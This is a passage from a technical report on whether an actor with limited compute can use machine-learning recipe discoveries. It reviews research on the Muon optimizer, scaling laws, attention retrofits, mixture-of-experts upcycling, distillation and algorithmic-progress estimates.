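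Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, was trained with Muon, and an otherwise identical model was trained with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, and the AdamW model scored 29.3%. The two were almost level on general knowledge, and the AdamW model was ahead on one reasoning test. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on both a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. The gain may still shrink as models grow.

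Moonlight's pretraining took about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, by the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. If the 52% figure held for that run, AdamW would have needed about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to get equally far, so Muon would have saved roughly half the compute. Someone who already has an equally good model trained with AdamW can't recover the extra compute spent on training it. Muon wouldn't reduce the compute needed to run that model either, because the optimizer is used only during training.

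Someone with a model pretrained with AdamW could still use Muon for later training. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Moonlight, which was pretrained with Muon, and its AdamW-pretrained twin with each optimizer. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the average score on four tests from 55.7% to 59.2% for Moonlight, but only from 56.2% to 56.7% for the twin. So Muon clearly helped only when the model had also been pretrained with it. On Qwen2.5-7B, a public model, fine-tuning with Muon did slightly worse than with AdamW on three tests and four points worse on the fourth. Liu and colleagues called this an optimizer mismatch and left the explanation to others.

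*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) shows that two optimizers can fit the same data perfectly and still end at different weights. Suppose a model must produce 10 from the inputs (3, 1) by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Starting from zero, a simplified version of Adam, the older form of AdamW, arrives at the weights (2.5, 2.5), while a simplified Muon arrives at (3, 1). Both give exactly 10. Adam keeps the largest single weight as small as possible, while Muon limits how much the weight matrix can stretch an input in any direction. In a large model, this difference leaves the weights with different structures, and Qu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with the other optimizer disturbs what the model has learned.

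Researchers took two 561-million-parameter models, one pretrained with Adam and the other with Muon, and finetuned each with both optimizers. Even after they tried many learning rates, each model did slightly better with the optimizer used in its pretraining. Using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, reduced the penalty for switching optimizers by 78% for the Adam model and 39% for the Muon model.

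The newest evidence suggests that the mismatch penalty comes mostly from training settings such as the learning rate. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with seven different blends of AdamW and Muon, then fine-tuned each with the same seven blends. Using the same blend in both stages did no better than the separate effects of the two stages would predict. In continued pretraining, matching seemed to help when every combination used the same learning rate, but the advantage vanished once each had its own best rate. Liu and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all four of their combinations, which may explain part of their result. This doesn't explain the small penalty that Qu and colleagues found, although they fine-tuned on only one narrow body of text. Matching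 did reduce forgetting in Zhao and colleagues' experiments too.

Zhao and colleagues also compare what each stage contributes, which is more useful for our question. The table gives average scores on six tests.

| Tokens in pretraining | Pretraining optimizer | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | AdamW | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| 24 billion | Muon | 17.0% | 18.8% |
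| 193 billion | AdamW | 22.0% | 21.9% |
| 193 billion | Muon | 24.7% | 27.6% |

With the shorter pretraining, switching from AdamW to Muon in both stages added 3.0 points, while switching only in fine-tuning added 1.4. With the longer pretraining, switching in both stages added 5.6 points, while switching only in fine-tuning added nothing. The second case is probably the better guide to frontier models, which have had very long pretraining. Results on public models are consistent with this. Muon beat AdamW by 3 points on Llama 2-7B, an older model with less pretraining, but by less than a point on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the differences were also under a point, and one favoured AdamW.

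A new optimizer can lower pretraining loss yet produce a model that does worse after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimizers across nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better for a given amount of forgetting. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest.

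This seems to conflict with the table above, where Muon was ahead at about 160 tokens per parameter in a larger model. The disagreement may be partly because Li and colleagues measured losses while Zhao and colleagues measured test scores. If Li and colleagues are right, an actor stuck with an AdamW model is missing less than the pretraining figures suggest. A lower pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee a better finished model.

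Actors with little compute can still get some benefit from Muon, but only a modest one. It saves memory in fine-tuning because it keeps one running average per weight, where AdamW keeps two, and it may give slightly better results.

### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling-law discovery dates from 2022. Google DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which was a normal ratio at the time. An influential 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

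Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this by training more than 400 models. In one set of experiments they fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they had seen too little text. The best size lay in between, and the experimenters repeated the exercise for nine budgets to see how it moved. They also fitted a formula to their results:

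L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by training on too few tokens. With a fixed compute budget, N × D is roughly fixed, so reducing one of these two terms raises the other.

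All the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used showed that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2 times. They traced part of the 2020 study's error to its learning rate schedule. The learning rate normally falls during a run, but the 2020 study used one schedule for every model and took readings partway through, before the rate had fallen as far as it would in a finished run. This made short training look less effective than it is and skewed the law towards larger models.

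For Gopher's budget, they predicted that a model a quarter of the size should train on four times as much text. They built it and called it Chinchilla. The rule of 6 shows how similar the two budgets were:

Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better on 51 of the subjects and worse on four, and it needed about a quarter of the compute to run. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different data mixture, which may explain part of the gap. But the predicted effect was large and appeared on almost every test.

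Gopher's owners couldn't use this discovery to turn their model into Chinchilla. The finding was that Gopher should have had 70 billion parameters, but its 280 billion had been trained to work together, and methods of cutting a model down also need more training. The alternative was to keep all 280 billion parameters and train the model on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of that size should be trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and that the whole run would take 17.2 times Gopher's compute.

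That figure somewhat overstates the compute needed for a repair, because the result would have been a far better model than Chinchilla. To match Chinchilla, Gopher would have needed at most the same 1.4 trillion tokens, since a larger model trained on the same text should do at least as well. The extra 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the original run. Even then, the repair could have taken about three times as much compute as training Chinchilla from scratch, and the repaired model would still have needed four times as much compute to run. The learning rate was another practical obstacle. It had already fallen on a schedule that ended at 300 billion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that models do best when the schedule matches the full length of the run.

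Developers now mostly ignore the rule of thumb from this work, 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to run a model heavily will prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because each use is cheaper. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

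Owners can still use a scaling law to find out what is wrong with an existing model. Gopher's owners learned that it had been trained on too little text for its size, so any compute they had for continued pretraining was worth using on it. By the same reasoning, more of the same text would help a model like Qwen3-8B very little, because it has already seen so much for its size.

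## Putting recipe discoveries into a model that already exists

Developers can sometimes change the design of a finished model without retraining it from scratch. They keep the weights that still fit, work out starting values for any new parts, and train the altered model until the old and new parts work together. Each discovery they can add this way is a counterexample to the first premise. Its importance depends on how much training the change takes and whether it makes the model more capable or only cheaper to run.

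### Changing the attention mechanism

Retrofits have worked best on attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the scores to mix their values. Most models do this in many parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The model stores the old keys and values in the KV cache and rereads them all for every token it writes. With long texts, the cache takes up a lot of memory and is slow to read.

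One remedy is to let several heads share their keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, gave this design to an existing Google model, T5-XXL:

1. They sorted the heads into eight groups.
2. Within each group, they averaged the tables of weights that produce the keys, and did the same for the values. If one head had 0.4 at some position and another had 0.6, the shared table got 0.5.
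3. They continued pretraining on the original data for 5% of the original number of steps.

The converted model averaged 47.1 on seven tests of summarising, translating and answering questions, against 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51. Averaging the heads' tables worked best, followed by keeping one head's table and then by using random values, so the conversion worked better the more of the trained model it preserved. Ainslie and colleagues didn't have the compute to train the same design from scratch, so we don't know whether a fresh run would have done better.

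Newer conversions need a far smaller share of the original training. In latent attention, a DeepSeek design, the cache holds one short vector per token, and the model rebuilds all the heads' keys and values from it. *MLAfication* (Wang, Xie and Ji, 2026) added this to finished models by splitting the weight matrices that produce keys and values into narrower ones whose product is close to the original. It then trained only the altered attention weights, to bring the converted model's next-token probabilities closer to the original model's on the same text.

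Converting Qwen3-8B took 1.2 billion tokens, about 1/30,000 of the model's pretraining data, and shrank its cache by 81%. The converted model averaged 3.4 points lower on six commonsense tests, and 2.1 lower on a score for long texts, than a copy of the original that had the same amount of extra training. A milder conversion of Qwen2.5-7B cut the cache by 44% and lost only half a point on the commonsense tests. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method raised the number of tokens served per second by up to 5.35 times.

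Qwen3 divides each key by its own size, which varies from token to token, and this prevents the shortcut that makes latent attention fast. Earlier conversion methods didn't work on models with this feature. Wang and colleagues first got around the problem by replacing the varying size with a fixed average. In a check on texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, that average stayed between 0.82 and 0.83, so they could use one number for all lengths.

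### DeepSeek's sparse attention

The most complete example of a retrofit on a large model comes from DeepSeek, which describes it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model that could read 128,000 tokens at once, and gave it sparse attention. Each token now attends to only 2,048 earlier tokens. A small add-on called the lightning indexer chooses them by giving every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

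I(t, s) = w₁ · ReLU(q₁ · k) + w₂ · ReLU(q₂ · k) + …

The small queries q and the weights w are computed from token t, and the small key k is computed from token s. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For an indexer with two heads, products of 3 and −2 with weights of 0.5 and 1 give a score of 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. The model keeps the tokens with the highest scores.

DeepSeek added the indexer in three stages:

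1. Engineers froze all the existing weights and left full attention switched on. They trained only the indexer, for 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the existing attention concentrated on.
2. They switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 943.7 billion tokens, so that it could adapt to seeing fewer tokens. The learning rate was less than a hundredth of the rate in the first stage, which kept the changes to the old weights small.
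3. They repeated post-training with sparse attention in place.

The second stage used about 3% as many tokens as the 32 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain the smaller of its next two models. DeepSeek compared the old and new designs after the same post-training and found similar benchmark results. The two versions also had close ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, and the new version scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts.

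Sparse attention made the model cheaper to run. At the end of a 128,000-token text, full attention covers 64 times as many tokens as sparse attention. The indexer still scans every token, but it needs much less arithmetic for each. DeepSeek-V3.2 also reasons better than its predecessor, but DeepSeek attributes this mainly to more reinforcement learning on the same base and to new training tasks.

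Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University repeated the conversion with far less training (*GLM-5*, 2026). Their base model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The developers trained the indexer on 2.8 billion tokens and the whole model on another 20 billion, in total about 1/1,250 of the original data. The sparse version was better on two of four long-text tests, equal on one and 3.3 points worse on the other. After the developers fine-tuned both versions on the same data, the results were level.

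By the rule of 6, this took about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand Blackwell-class chips could do that in under two hours, compared with 88 days for the base model's whole training. The real job would take longer, because the rule leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, which is substantial for texts of 200,000 tokens. An actor who could never pretrain GLM-5 could still easily do it.

The first stage, which trains only the indexer and leaves every original weight unchanged, is useful on its own. When GLM-5's developers tried it on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the score on a long-text test fell from 79.2 to 71.4 at 128,000 tokens but hardly changed on shorter texts. After 150 billion tokens of joint training, the gap at 128,000 tokens was 0.35 points. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes training indexers for four frozen Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using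 an H200 chip.

### Linear attention

Sparse attention is easy to retrofit because it changes little of what the model computes. GLM-5's developers estimate that 90% of the attention entries in long texts are redundant, and the indexer learns to skip those. Linear attention changes much more of the computation. It replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the model updates after each token, so the model can no longer look up an earlier token exactly.

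GLM-5's developers tested the difference on a model with 9 billion parameters. They replaced half of its attention layers with ones that need less compute and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. Some versions used sliding windows, in which a token attends only to the few thousand tokens before it. Others used Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention. The table gives scores at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

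| Version | Finding information in long texts (RULER) | Finding code (RepoQA) | Learning from examples (HELMET-ICL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 75.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Windows in every second layer | 44.9 | 39.3 | 63.5 |
| Windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 | 74.8 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet, reusing more old weights | 67.0 | 58.5 | 81.8 |

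Every version became less accurate at finding things, although they trained on more than eight times as many tokens as GLM-5's sparse conversion. The version that reused more of the original model's weights beat ordinary Gated DeltaNet on all three tests and beat the original model at learning from examples.

Replacing all the attention layers with linear ones can badly damage a model. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025), Mistral-7B kept 74% of its average score after full conversion and light retraining, while Llama3-8B kept 51%, hardly more than the 48% it kept with attention removed altogether. Better methods or longer training might recover more, but most developers now leave some full-attention layers in place.

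Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, found that it matters which full-attention layers they kept. After choosing these, they copied the attention weights of the other layers into their replacements, trained the replacements to reproduce the old layers' outputs, trained the whole model to match the original's predictions, and finished with a little fine-tuning. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) replaces as many as 75% of the full-attention layers in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

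The compute needed for these conversions is also falling. Copied weights don't determine how quickly the new memory should fade or how strongly each token should change it, so much of a converted model's training can go toward correcting bad starting values. The method in *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) estimates those values from the old model's attention and reaches the same level of recovery with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens. This discovery concerns retrofitting itself, and an actor with little compute could use it directly.

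Conversion poses a further problem for an actor who has only the post-trained model. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that converting a model on ordinary pretraining text may weaken the instruction-following and alignment it gained in post-training, and that restoring them efficiently is an open problem. DeepSeek avoided this by converting a base checkpoint and then repeating post-training, which takes data and compute that the actor might not have.

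### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

The retrofits so far mostly save money. Sparse upcycling is an attempt to make a model better by giving it more weights. It starts from a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, and turns it into a mixture of experts:

1. Engineers copy each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes tokens one at a time, to make several identical experts, typically eight.
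2. They add a router with random weights, which sends each token to two of the eight.
3. They copy all the other weights unchanged and continue pretraining.

The experts are identical at first, so the new model predicts as well as the old one whichever experts the router selects. The experts then become different as they train on different tokens. A model with eight experts has about six times as many weights as the original dense model but needs only 1.75 times as much compute per token.

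The alternative is to train the same mixture of experts from random weights, and researchers have disagreed about which is better. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) describes two conflicting results. In early work by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, the upcycled model stayed ahead until the model trained from scratch had used 120% as many tokens as the original dense model. Muennighoff and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they developed OLMoE, an open model. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the dense model in that test had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but a mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and had passed it by the 600 billion mark.

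Liew and colleagues trained many small models to find out what decides the matter, and fitted this formula for a model of fixed size:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the loss, D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, and D₂ is the number used after the conversion. The other symbols are positive constants. Training the dense model on more tokens lowers the loss at the start. But D₁ also appears in the exponent of D₂, so a larger D₁ makes the loss fall more slowly as D₂ grows. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a heavily trained block are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to specialise.

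We can put the fitted values into the version of the formula that includes model size. Suppose a dense model has 1 billion parameters and has trained on 100 billion tokens. If its owner upcycles it into a mixture of experts and trains it on 10 billion more, a mixture of experts trained from scratch would need about 16 billion tokens to match it. At about 50 billion tokens each, the two would perform equally well, and beyond that the one trained from scratch would be better. The curves cross at a shallow angle, so a small error in the fit would move the crossing point a long way.

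The crossing point matters less to someone who already has the dense model and has the budget for only a short continuation. Upcycling wins in that case, according to both Liew and colleagues and *Supercharging Olmo-core*. Some developers still choose upcycling for new models. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a multilingual family made this way, with the dense blocks divided into finer experts because plain copying makes the experts less likely to diversify. It reports that training converged faster as a result.

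But a frontier model may already be a mixture of experts, as GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity Large are, which leaves nothing to upcycle. An actor with such a model could try to enlarge it another way, for instance by stacking copies of its layers. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) compared a model grown this way from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The grown model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

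### Adding better data late

Continued pretraining on better data can make a model more capable without changing its architecture. GLM-5's developers trained their base model on 27 trillion tokens, then used another 1.5 trillion, about 5% of the total, for mid-training. This stage extended the length of text the model could handle from 4,000 tokens to 200,000 and included long examples of agents at work.

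Reasoning data helps at this stage too. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which adding mathematical text and long worked solutions during mid-training improved both the base model and the results of later reinforcement learning. It also notes that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, included instructions and reasoning traces in mid-training.

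It is less clear how much of the benefit of early data can be recovered by adding the data later. As the previous section described, a model without reasoning data in pretraining didn't catch up when Akter and colleagues doubled its fine-tuning data, but they didn't try a long stage of continued pretraining instead. They also found that more fine-tuning data can do harm. When they doubled the large, mixed-quality fine-tuning collection for a model that had seen plenty of reasoning data in pretraining, its average score barely moved, from 32.8% to 33.0%, and its mathematics score fell by 4.9 points.

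The mix of data in a late stage also matters. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in an artificial world where some facts appeared only on their own, then tested it on chains of reasoning that used those facts. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone, and longer chains generally called for more single facts. If this holds for large models, an actor shouldn't fill a short training stage with reasoning traces alone.

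The returns from late training also shrink as a model sees more data. Liew and Kato did more than 450 training runs on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Some of these runs continued pretraining general models on code or mathematics, and the formula for upcycling fitted their results as well. A base model with more pretraining started with a lower loss on the new text, but each further token improved it less. Mixing a quarter of the old data into the new didn't remove the effect.

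Taken literally, the formula implies that a less-trained model would eventually overtake a better-trained one if both were trained on enough new data. Liew and Kato looked for this effect by enlarging a tiny model and training it on around 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Their evidence therefore supports diminishing returns but gives no reason to prefer a weaker base model.

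### Using the old model as a teacher

When the old weights don't fit a new design, developers can still use the old model to train its replacement. In distillation, the new model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the old model (the teacher) gives to all possible next tokens. The student gets more information from each piece of text than it would in ordinary pretraining, which uses only the token that actually came next. The student can be smaller than the teacher or have a different architecture.

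The teacher isn't free to run, though. For each token, its predictions take 2 operations per parameter, and training the student takes the usual 6. Consider Gopher's owners, who learned from the Chinchilla scaling law that their 280-billion-parameter model should have had 70 billion. They could have used Gopher to teach a smaller model, at a cost per token, in billions of operations, of

2 × 280 + 6 × 70 = 980

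compared with 6 × 70 = 420 for training the small model alone. Each token would have cost 2.3 times as much. Distillation would have saved compute only if the student needed less than 43% as many tokens, and even then it would have been a large run.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that distillation works better than ordinary pretraining under some conditions and worse under others. The attention conversions described above avoid much of the compute needed to train a student from scratch, because the student starts with most of the teacher's weights. Wang and colleagues' student also shares the teacher's frozen weights in memory, so storing both models takes little more memory than storing one.

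A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Distillation can therefore give an actor a cheaper copy of a model, but not the lower loss that a better architecture would reach in a full pretraining run. It adds ability only when the teacher can do something the student can't. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained copies of the same base model separately in fields such as mathematics and programming, mainly by reinforcement learning, and then trained one model on the specialists' answers. That model nearly matched them all, and further reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. The new ability came from the specialists' training, and distillation combined it in a single model.

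### Are heavily trained models harder to change?

Liew and Kato's diminishing returns are one sign that long pretraining makes a model harder to improve. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect, where more pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model had kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

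To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The noise worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining therefore improves the base model but makes each later change more harmful, and beyond some point the harm outweighs the improvement. Smaller changes postpone that point but limit how much the model can learn.

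It is hard to tell whether this would be a problem for an actor with a frontier model. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but Springer and colleagues didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. GLM-5 trained on about 700 tokens per active parameter, or 38 per total parameter, and nobody has established which count matters. If the effect depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, large models may be less affected than small ones.

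The attention conversions are weak evidence that more pretraining data doesn't make a model harder to retrofit. When Wang and colleagues cut each model's cache by 81%, Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8, although Qwen3-8B had twice as much pretraining data. The models also differ in other ways. In addition, successful retrofits tend to change the old weights as little as possible. Wang and colleagues trained 11% of Qwen3-8B's weights and froze the rest, and DeepSeek used a very low learning rate. A discovery that required large changes throughout a model would be a harder test.

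### Where the first premise holds

Not all architecture discoveries require a new pretraining run. Developers have added grouped, latent and sparse attention to finished models, sometimes with less than a thousandth of the original training data and little or no loss of quality. These changes all do nearly the same job as the part they replace, but use less memory or computation.

The premise looks much stronger for architectures meant to lower the loss, such as attention residuals and hyper-connections. None of the conversions above changes how information passes between layers. DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, but it introduced a version of hyper-connections only with DeepSeek-V4, along with another new attention design and the Muon optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new models, pretrained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The smaller one's base model beat V3.2's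 on most benchmarks with fewer active parameters. This doesn't prove that a retrofit would have failed, because DeepSeek may have preferred to try everything in a run it was already planning.

A fresh run also lets developers adjust the parts of a recipe to one another. When GLM-5's developers combined latent attention with the Muon optimizer, the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, was 48.9, compared with 53.3 with grouped attention. They changed Muon to treat each attention head's weights separately, and the score rose to 51.8. Someone who adds latent attention to a finished model can't change the optimizer used to train the rest of it.

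We think the premise that these discoveries require a new pretraining run is about half true for data. Mid-training on new material can add real abilities, but Akter and colleagues' results suggest that some of the benefit depends on introducing it early. The premise is almost entirely true for optimizers, because a finished model contains no optimizer to replace. It is nearly as true for scaling laws. An owner who learns that a model is the wrong size can enlarge it or distil it into a smaller one, but a fresh run tends to give better results once there is enough compute for a long one.

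So an actor with little compute can use more recipe discoveries than the premise allows, though mostly to run its model with less compute. This helps a lot if the model does research, because a conversion that lets the same chips serve five times as many tokens lets the actor run roughly five times as many automated researchers. But a recent frontier model may already contain the best-known efficiency improvements. GLM-5 had both latent and sparse attention when it came out, so an actor that has it would gain only from efficiency discoveries made since then.

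## Whether recipe discoveries can be found, and pay off, at small scale

An actor that can't add a discovery to an existing model can still pretrain a small model with it. With 1,000 Blackwell-class chips, a run of 10²³ FLOP takes a little over a day. How useful this is depends on how much of the discovery's benefit appears in small models. Selling discoveries or saving them for a later large run is harder, because the actor must judge from small experiments which ones will work at full size.

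### The older estimate of progress

The eight-month halving time for training compute that RAND's report cites comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to them with one addition. Progress makes a model with N parameters and D training tokens behave like a larger model trained on more text:

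effective N = N · e^(at)

effective D = D · e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are rates of progress. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pretraining.

Epoch AI, in a 2026 newsletter, calls such estimates incredibly uncertain. This estimate assumes that all labs have equally good software at the same time, and one critic has argued that true progress could be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating other estimates of six to eight months as confirmation, since some measure the cost of training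 a model and others the cost of running one.

The most important assumption for a small actor is that progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If that were true, a recipe worth ten times the compute to OpenAI would also be worth ten times the compute to a university. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas that let the scaling exponents change, and these fitted almost as well, so their data don't settle whether the assumption holds.

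### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues' estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular innovations. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, the method of marking token positions, and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range.

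Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, were worth 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the innovations partly overlapped. For three things they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues took factors from other studies: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The total is

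7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is about 290 times too small.

They suspected that some innovations are worth more in larger runs. To check, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each design's best results:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer without the modern improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements helped by nearly the same factor at every size.

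The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 looks small but compounds. Suppose an old and a new recipe have these exponents and do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. With 1,000 times as much compute, the new recipe's removable loss falls to 1,000^(−0.093), or 53% of its starting value. To reach 53%, the old recipe needs its compute to grow by a factor k, where

k^(−0.067) = 1,000^(−0.093)

k = 1,000^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 14,600

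So the old recipe needs 14,600 times the original compute and the new one only 1,000 times, which makes the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain 14.6. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Compute used with the new recipe | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.4 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 15 |
| 10²² FLOP | 520 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 18,600 |

A researcher who tested only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would prefer a minor adjustment worth a constant factor of 3.

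The transformer already outperformed the LSTM at the smallest sizes. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and smaller innovations brought the total to about 3,360-fold. The gain they set out to explain was 6.5 times larger. The transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing accounted for 88% of the doublings in the estimated total.

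Chinchilla's gain also grows with compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

The large numbers are uncertain because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the gap between their exponents by up to 25% would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Better LSTM settings might also narrow the gap. The conclusion that gains were much smaller at low compute rests more on direct measurement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought a gain of perhaps 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32 times they allow for better hardware.

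Mixture-of-experts designs may resemble the transformer in having an advantage that grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found this pattern in comparisons with dense models. One put the advantage at 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other put it at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, *Notes* also calculates that algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have improved it only 155-fold if everyone had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

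How much this hurts an actor with little compute depends on how much it has. An actor with eight chips would miss most of the benefit of a discovery like the transformer. But an actor with 1,000 chips can do many runs of 10²³ FLOP, each larger than the 2023 runs in this analysis. If a new discovery improved the exponent as much as the transformer did, its gain would grow by a further factor of about 15 between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The actor with 1,000 chips would miss that further growth but still get the gain available at 10²³ FLOP, though only in models much weaker than the one it already has.

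### Better data may account for much of the progress

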